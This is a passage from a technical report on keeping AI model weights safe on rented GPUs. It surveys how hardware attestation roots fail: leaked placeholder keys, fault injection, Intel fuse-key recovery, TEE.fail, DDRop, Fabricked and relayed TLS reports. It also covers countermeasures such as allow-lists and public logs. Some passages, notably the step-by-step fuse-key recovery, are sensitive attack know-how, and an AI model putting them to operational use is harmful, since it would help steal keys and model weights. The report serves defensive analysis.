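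This flaw affects rented accelerators because an AMD processor can run the confidential virtual machine that feeds an H100. Malicious microcode on that processor could expose the weights without compromising the GPU or its keys.

In the PKfail case, the private half of a signing key did leak. Secure Boot, which is meant to stop a PC from starting unapproved software, relies on a master key called the Platform Key. American Megatrends International (AMI), a firmware supplier, apparently included a test key in its reference code, and many PC makers never replaced it. Binarly (2025) found that the key's label contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". According to Binarly's *PKfail*, anyone with the private half can change the lists of approved and forbidden software and so bypass Secure Boot.

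The private half of one such key leaked in 2023, according to Binarly, while TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive* reports that it was on GitHub in 2022. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) counts 813 products with untrusted test keys, and heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot* reports more than 900 affected computers. PC makers can fix the problem by generating their own key in a hardware security module and distributing it in a firmware update.

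AMD's example key and AMI's test key were both placeholders that reached finished products. An accelerator could have the same fault, especially if its designer builds on somebody else's root of trust and has to supply several secret values of its own. The fault could be harder to repair than on a PC, because a placeholder in the chip's fuses or fixed boot code might be permanent. Binarly points out that another Intel boot protection stores the hash of its key in fuses, which are hard to update.

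### Fault attacks on AMD's security processor

Attackers can also extract keys from finished chips that the vendor provisioned correctly. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues did so in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), an attack on the small security processor that manages encrypted virtual machines on AMD's server chips. At boot, fixed code checks whether the public key in the firmware storage is AMD's. The team briefly lowered the supply voltage during this check, which made it accept their own key, and the processor then ran firmware they had signed. The attack worked on the first three Zen generations of AMD's server processors.

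Their firmware could decrypt a virtual machine's memory and read the secrets behind the chip's endorsement key, which serves as a device identity key. AMD's newer scheme derives that key from the chip's secret and its firmware version, much as DICE does, so that an update replaces a compromised key. Updating didn't help here, because the team had read the secret itself and could derive a valid key for any version.

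With those keys, an attacker can fake attestation reports for a machine somewhere else, so they need physical access to only one processor, which they can buy. Fixed boot code can't be changed after a chip is made, so a full repair needs new silicon. Outsiders have little basis for judging how well NVIDIA's countermeasures against fault injection work.

### Recovering Intel's fuse keys

Intel encrypts the secrets in its chips' fuses so that a microscope image of the fuses isn't enough to read them. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* explains how the company got around this encryption in Intel's management engine, a small processor that runs much of a PC's security software. Each chip has its own fused secrets, but a single fuse encryption key protects the secrets of every chip in a generation. LWN.net's *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020)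 had already relayed Positive Technologies' warning about this shared key.

The researchers first needed the encrypted secrets. Intel's chips have a debugging mode that gives wide access to the hardware but hides the real fuses. The team entered that mode, changed some access settings, and used the chip's own voltage regulator to reset the circuit that enforces the mode. The chip returned to its locked state with the changed settings still in place, which let the team read the encrypted fuses.

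To decrypt them, the team needed the fuse encryption key, which the management engine's firmware can use but not read. They recovered it one byte at a time:

1. They had the key storage load the key into the AES engine, encrypted a known block and noted the result.
2. They overwrote one byte of the loaded key with a guess and encrypted the same block again.
3. If the result was unchanged, the guess was right. Otherwise they tried another value.
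4. They repeated this for each byte.

A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. Intel had built protection against such overwriting but not switched it on for this key. The researchers recovered and published the keys for two families of low-cost chips, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) replies that the researchers had physical access to machines with outdated firmware, and that a manufacturer had skipped a recommended final step on one of them. It says a fully updated and properly configured machine isn't susceptible. This is a fair answer for someone worried about data on their own laptop, but a weaker one against impersonation, because an attacker who wants a genuine chip's identity can choose an old, badly configured machine. Including a version number in the keys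 wouldn't help either, because according to Positive Technologies, someone who has the decrypted root secrets can recalculate the derived keys for any firmware version.

In a similar dispute about SGX, the reassurances proved wrong. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an SGX root key from a Gemini Lake chip. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted and that breaking the encryption would affect only that one system. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* agreed that the encrypted keys were useless to an attacker. According to CyberMaterial's *Intel Faces SGX Vulnerability Concerns*, Ermolov answered that all chips of the same microarchitecture share the wrapping key that encrypts these keys, and that he hoped to find it.

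On 31 March 2026 he announced that he had. Intel (2026) says the claim concerns only Gemini Lake and its refreshed version, used in Celeron and Pentium Silver processors, and that TDX isn't affected. In April the company revised an earlier advisory, Intel (2022), to list the shared key as a medium-severity vulnerability, and it plans no further mitigations. Its attestation service now refers to that advisory for at least one of the affected versions, but Intel calls this change informational. Relying parties that still accept these chips have to decide for themselves whether to stop.

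The shared key alone doesn't expose every chip's secrets, because an attacker still has to extract the encrypted secrets from each chip. There is also no demonstration of this attack on current server processors. But Caliptra also encrypts its fused seed with a key that is the same for a whole class of chips. The Intel cases suggest that such a key can hinder attackers for a while, but that a vendor shouldn't count on it for the life of an accelerator.

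Keys can also escape through ordinary engineering tools. Positive Technologies describes an Intel debugging module, absent from normal firmware, that can read the fused secrets. It calls the module a "real backdoor", though its researchers have never seen a copy. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers took attestation keys by tapping the memory bus, an attack Intel treats as outside its threat model.

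### Intel's two root secrets

Intel gives each SGX processor two root secrets, which limits the damage if someone steals Intel's records. The first is the root provisioning key. A hardware security module in an offline Intel facility generates it, and Intel keeps a copy, according to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*. When a processor requests a certificate, it includes a key derived from this secret. Intel derives the same key from its copy and checks that they match, so that only genuine Intel processors get certificates. The second is the root sealing key, a separate random secret that Intel says it does not copy.

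| | Root provisioning key | Root sealing key |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Showing Intel that the processor is genuine | Deriving most other keys, including those for stored data |
| Copy at Intel | Yes, in a database | Deleted, according to Intel |
| Effect of a theft from Intel's database | Thief can pose as those processors when asking for certificates | None |
| Effect of extraction from the chip | Secret is exposed | Secret is exposed |

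Because Intel keeps the provisioning key, it can calculate which keys a processor should have after a firmware update, which Graphcore can't do for ITX. But this also means Intel has a database that could be used to impersonate a great many processors.

The separation is less complete on the processor. *SGAxe* exploited a flaw in how Intel processors handle data internally to recover the sealing key of Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs attestation reports. The processor stores its attestation key encrypted under that sealing key, so the attack exposed the attestation key too. Splitting the root secrets protects customers against theft from Intel, but an attacker who extracts a sealing key from a chip may still be able to impersonate that chip.

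An accelerator vendor could adopt the same split. It could keep secrets for certifying its devices but make sure that memory keys and sealed data never depended on them. A thief who copied the vendor's records could then impersonate accelerators but couldn't read anything they had already encrypted.

### What vendors disclose about injection and deletion

Vendors usually respond to a leaked identity key by revoking it, and Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the format of Intel's revocation lists. But the vendor has to know about the leak first. A worker who copies keys during injection leaves no damaged chip as evidence, so customers have good reason to ask where injection takes place and who can see the keys.

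Intel has addressed part of this problem. Safeheron, which makes key-storage products, writes that Intel sends the provisioning keys to several production sites. According to Positive Technologies, Intel encrypts the management engine's secrets as soon as it generates them, before they go to the factory. If every vendor did this, a worker at the programming station would see only ciphertext.

The origin of the sealing key is less clear. Morphisms says the key originates inside the processor. But Intel says that after burning the key into the fuses it "removes all traces of the key from its systems", which suggests that those systems handled it. A customer posting as essencejay asked Intel how it ensures the privacy of this key and got much the same assurance. Neither answer mentions an outside audit or any other evidence that a customer could examine.

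NVIDIA says it destroys every other copy of the H100's identity key, but deletion is hard to prove afterwards, because a missing record looks the same whether the vendor erased the only copy or somebody took another. To verify the claim, an auditor would have to be present during provisioning, with access to the machines that generate the keys and to their backups. Generating the key on the die leaves less to audit, because the auditor can look for ways the secret could leave the chip instead of trying to account for every copy.

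## What attestation proves when its root is suspect

The owner of the weights can't watch the provisioning line or photograph the die. What the owner gets is a signed report, and if it passes, the owner releases the model key. For an H100 the report has 64 hashes, so in simplified form the chip computes

report = Sign_sk(N ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ h₆₄)

Here sk is the attestation key, N is the owner's random number, and each h is a hash of some firmware or setting. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of a check, including whether N matches, when the certificates expire and whether NVIDIA has revoked them. If these checks of data and signatures all pass, the owner knows that somebody with a certified key signed these measurements after the owner sent N.

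Owners usually conclude more than that before they send the weights.

| What the owner concludes | What a valid report supports | How the conclusion can be false |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the report | A certified key signed it | Somebody copied the key |
| The chip matches its design | The reported hashes match the expected ones | The die contains an extra or altered circuit |
| The chip is in the data centre I rent from | Nothing | The operator answers from a machine elsewhere |
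| My connection ends at that chip | Depends on how the software ties the report to the connection | An attacker forwards another machine's report |
| My job is running on it | The chip reported the right software when it signed | The host changes something afterwards |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, similarly treats hardware isolation, software measurement, and custody of the machine as separate things that people tend to confuse. Ordinary attestation covers only the software measurement.

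### Perfect reports from a bad die, or from no die

A trojaned die can sign a report that passes verification because the signature covers hashes of firmware, and a foundry can add a circuit without changing any firmware. The die also calculates the hashes, so a trojan in that part of the chip could substitute the expected hash for the real one. The chip could then run altered firmware and still pass.

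Someone with a stolen key can sign a valid attestation report on an ordinary laptop, without the accelerator's compute die, as in the earlier example of a leaked H100 key.

An honest chip, a trojaned chip and the laptop all produce equally valid signatures when given the same key, random number and hashes. The owner therefore can't tell from the report alone which one signed it, however good the verification software is, and needs information from another source.

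Between 2025 and 2026 researchers demonstrated several other ways to get a false conclusion from a valid report.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Assumption that failed | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host's software | An up-to-date processor keeps its key secret, and the CPU and GPU reports come from the same machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
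| DDRop | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Memory returns the latest value written to it | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software and firmware | Writes by AMD's security processor reach memory | AMD issued patches |
| Relayed reports | A position on the network and a leaked connection key | The report and the connection have the same endpoint | Several suppliers published advisories |

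### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) targets the CPU that feeds the accelerator. A server CPU's memory modules plug into the circuit board, so the bus connecting them to the CPU is much easier to reach than the wires to an accelerator's HBM. The team used second-hand parts to build an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

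The attack works because Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

ciphertext = E_k(address, plaintext)

Unlike the formula in MgX, this one has no version number, so if the CPU writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. Someone who taps the bus can't decrypt the data but can recognise repeats. The researchers used such patterns to recover an Intel provisioning certification key from a machine with Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate". Intel certifies this key for one processor, and the key in turn certifies the keys that sign reports. With it, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report without a protected environment.

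Older SGX processors for PCs didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the encryption to cover up to a terabyte.

The researchers then tested the consequences for accelerators. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a confidential virtual machine as their trust anchor, the team explains in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The team combined the CPU evidence it had already forged with an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, accepted this evidence, and their GPU work then ran without any TEE protection.

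The attack used a borrowed but genuine GPU report and did not involve extracting NVIDIA's fused key. A laboratory that sent its weights to such a machine would have lost them in the virtual machine, before they reached a GPU.

Intel replied that the research doesn't change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD likewise plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A software update wouldn't be enough in any case, because according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode can't change how the processor encrypts memory.

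The vendors designed these processors for data centres and left physical security to whoever runs the building. But many customers use a TEE because they don't want to trust that operator. A renter who relies on the vendors' threat model still has to trust the operator's staff not to open the server.

### DDRop and dropped writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can forge an attestation report without stealing a key. The researchers built a small interposer that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old value. That value still decrypts correctly, and memory encryption on these servers doesn't guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the latest value written.

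According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the interposer costs less than $200. It runs at the memory's full speed, while the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the bus down. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker can install it in minutes.

On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers read a victim's private memory. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original data, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. They demonstrated these two results only in TDX's default mode. They also overwrote the launch measurement, the hash that identifies what a virtual machine started with. The attacker's own virtual machine could then pass as one the customer trusts, with a signature from a genuine processor whose key nobody had stolen.

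SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but consider the attack outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

Early SGX provided freshness with stored version numbers and a hash tree, but server processor makers left freshness out so that they could protect large memories. MgX's on-die counters could provide it on an accelerator with little overhead, but they wouldn't protect the adjacent CPU.

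### Fabricked and AMD's internal routing

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) attacked SEV-SNP with software alone, so neither vendor can call it a physical attack. When a server starts, AMD's security processor writes a table that controls access to each page of memory. The researchers found that malicious motherboard firmware could divert those writes inside the chip package. The security processor still reported a successful start, but the table didn't protect anything. They used this to forge attestation reports and to turn on debugging in a victim's virtual machine.

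AMD's threat model treats motherboard firmware as untrusted because a cloud operator can replace it, so SEV-SNP should withstand this attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published an advisory in April 2026 with firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5 processors.

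Here the relying party can usefully reject reports from unpatched firmware. Because AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, an unpatched processor shouldn't be able to pass as a patched one. But the patch may not stop every attack of this kind. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same internal routing. It redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, and it too can produce valid reports with false contents.

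Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to analyze Intel's processors but found this infeasible because Intel's check of its own routing is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack of this kind on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that its design is better.

### Relayed reports

An attacker can also take a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and present it on a connection to a different endpoint. Owners usually reach a rented machine over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and "attested TLS" adds an attestation report to it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that a valid TLS identity and a valid report aren't enough if they belong to different endpoints.

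In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, they found that all seven allowed a relay, in which the client accepts a report from a machine other than the one it is connected to. The seven methods tie the report to values such as the client's random number or the server's public key, but none ties it securely to the keys that later encrypt the client's data.

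The attacker still needs a secret. In the affected Cocos AI software, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, someone who extracts the server's short-lived TLS key can relay or divert the session, because the attestation report covers that key but not the connection. The severity depends on how the key might leak. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that extracting it from the more robust designs would take a physical attack. But he sets aside bugs in the program inside the TEE, and the software that serves a large language model is big enough to have some. Sardar and colleagues count the relay as a failure that doesn't require physical access.

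Suppliers treated this as a flaw to fix. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and Edgeless Systems followed in July. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the affected products. The Cocos AI flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, against 5.9 for Fabricked, and Sardar and colleagues take this as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because TEE.fail isn't in the vulnerability database, and an attack that vendors exclude from their threat models can be worse than one they score.

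As a remedy, they recommend attesting after the handshake, when the final keys exist. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services* proposes a related method for existing programs, TLSLatch, which attests that the server's public Diffie-Hellman value, g^b, came from inside the protected environment. It holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. A relay should then fail because the attacker doesn't know b.

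### Tying the CPU's report to the GPU's

The borrowed NVIDIA report in TEE.fail suggests that owners should check the CPU and GPU together. Intel's Trust Authority service offers a "composite attestation". The service checks the TDX report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns both results. But it collects each chip's evidence independently, so two good results don't prove that the chips are in the same machine.

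The virtual machine could make the connection explicit. As Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe, a TDX report contains a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with anything it likes. It could check the GPU and then put in

H(N ‖ GPU certificate ‖ TLS public key)

where H is a hash function with a 64-byte output. An operator could no longer pair an honest virtual machine's report with a GPU that this virtual machine had never checked.

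Including a hash in the CPU's signed report doesn't help if the attacker has a signing key from the CPU, as in TEE.fail, because the attacker can write any hash into the field and sign it. Asking the GPU to sign the virtual machine's key wouldn't help either, because a genuine GPU in another machine will supply a fresh report for any random number that its host passes on.

The owner would be safer agreeing on a session key with the accelerator itself, as in GuardNN. A forger could still forward the accelerator's report but couldn't decrypt what the owner sent afterwards. On an H100, however, the virtual machine would still handle the plaintext weights before the accelerator received them.

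### Proof of location

TEE.fail and DDRop both require someone to reach the server. If the owner could confirm that the server was in a well-guarded data centre, a forger with a machine at home would fail the check. There are several ways to do this:

- Rezabek and colleagues compare the virtual machine's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. If the two reports come from different machines, their measurements shouldn't match.
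- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements have the provider sign a statement about each machine's identifier, which also appears in Intel's certificate for that machine.
- AMD lets a cloud provider use a signing key that is tied to that provider.

Sakurai points out that the last two each cover only one vendor's processors, and that the TPM adds its own weaknesses and takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds per report.

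All three rely on the data-centre operator. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because a provider caught opening its own servers would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain. That is plausible for a company that hosts thousands of ordinary customers, but less convincing when it hosts the weights of a frontier model, which might be worth more than its profit on the contract. A government could also compel the provider, and a single technician might act without the company's knowledge. Proof of location guards only against people outside the building, but the owner in the H100 example encrypted the weights mainly to protect them from people inside it.

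The proof can also go out of date. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) describe an operator who removes an endorsed machine from the data centre. With Intel's method, the machine keeps passing attestation until its endorsement expires or the provider updates its records.

Measuring response times gives some protection against a distant machine that answers for a local one. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so one extra millisecond in a round trip allows for a detour of at most 100 kilometres each way. But if a TPM takes 300 milliseconds to answer and this varies by 1 per cent, that 3-millisecond variation alone could hide a distance of 300 kilometres.

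Both papers leave supply-chain tampering out of scope. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest PUFs as part of a longer-term solution, together with hardware that outsiders can verify. Most of the protection would have to come from the verification, because a foundry that can simulate the PUF can also calculate its keys.

### Revocation

NVIDIA's check queries the revocation service and confirms that the answer contains a fresh random number, so an operator can't replay an old "not revoked" answer. Revocation works well when the vendor knows which key or firmware version is bad and has a good one to replace it, as AMD had after Fabricked.

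TEE.fail is a harder case because the key came from a machine with the best possible status. Intel could revoke that key if it learned of the theft, but it can't ask customers to require a corrected version, because none exists. Intel may never notice an attacker who extracts a key and uses it only once.

Once may be enough. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second:

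8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

An operator who already has the encrypted file needs only the model key to decrypt the weights, and the owner can release that key in a fraction of a second. Revoking the certificate an hour later protects the next customer but doesn't get the weights back.

An owner or cloud company can shorten the delay by keeping its own revocation list. Sakurai includes one in his design because a vendor may take time to act on a report. In his tests, checking the list added less than a millisecond.

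### Public logs of certificates and firmware

A public log would make secret certificates harder to use. The vendor would add every device certificate to the log, which nobody could edit without being detected, and relying parties would reject any certificate that wasn't in it.

Such logs usually store entries in a tree of hashes. Each entry is hashed, then each pair of hashes is combined into another hash, up to a single root that the log's operator signs. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. A log of a million certificates has 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is 640 bytes long. Relying parties also have to compare roots with one another, in case the operator shows different lists to different people.

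Suppose a thief has the key of a factory's CA and certifies a fake H100. Only the victim sees the certificate unless the thief has to publish it in a log. The vendor might then notice that there are more certificates than chips, or that one serial number has two identity keys. But someone has to check the log, and the victim may already have relied on the fake by the time anyone notices.

A log of firmware hashes would work in a similar way. A vendor couldn't give one customer a special version without publishing its hash.

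A log would not expose a key copied from a genuine chip, because that chip's certificate is already in the log. It would not expose a trojaned die either, because the die would have a normal entry. Vendors may also object that a complete list would let competitors work out how many chips each vendor makes.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance runs a related log of machine locations. As Sakurai describes it, several independent organisations manage a signed registry that only allows additions. Each addition needs a majority vote, and the evidence can include an in-person inspection by members. This is expensive per machine, but it prevents any single operator from adding a machine on its own.

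### Accepting only enrolled devices

With an allow-list, the relying party accepts only a short list of enrolled devices, instead of the usual policy of accepting every device the vendor has ever certified. Chuang and colleagues recommend allow-lists for processors in locations known to be secure.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one way to check that an attested processor belongs to a known organisation. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its report or in the vendor's certificates. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier. After the normal attestation, a relying party checks that the processor's identifier has one of these certificates. If an attacker extracts a key from their own machine, the vendor's certificate ties that key to an identifier the organisation hasn't certified, so the check fails. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds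 on Intel processors.

The prototype covers TEEs on Intel, AMD and Arm processors but not GPUs. For an H100, the owner could list the public half of the identity key, which never changes.

A shorter list reduces the number of keys that have to stay secret. Suppose each device key leaks independently with a probability of 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of n keys has leaked is

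P = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

| Devices accepted | Chance that at least one key is loose |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

The benefit of an allow-list is probably larger against a deliberate attacker. If a relying party accepts every certified device, the attacker can buy one, extract its key at leisure and use that key anywhere. With an allow-list, the attacker must reach one of the 1,000 machines on it or have copied a machine's key before it was enrolled.

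The result is only as reliable as the enrolment. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the enrolled machines and hardware compromised in the supply chain. He leaves both problems to the organisation, which he notes can reset some of an Intel machine's secrets during installation. As with Caliptra's field entropy, a laboratory that rents its machines would have to rely on the operator, in this case for the list of enrolled machines.

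The calculation also assumes that keys leak independently, which isn't true if the vendor's issuing CA key leaks. A thief could then certify a new key for an identifier that is already on the list, and TEE Anchor would accept the key because it compares identifiers rather than keys. Sakurai chose identifiers because the processors' keys change with security updates. A list of public keys would catch the forgery, but the owner would have to update it each time the keys changed.

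A trojan in every die also breaks the independence, and a list of public keys doesn't help against it. If the foundry weakened the random number generator that makes the keys, it could calculate all 1,000 at once. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance, again invented, of a flaw like this that exposes every key. With 1,000 devices, the total chance of a loose key is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

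or about 2 per cent. Cutting the list to ten devices brings it down to 1.01 per cent, and no list, however short, can bring it below 1 per cent.
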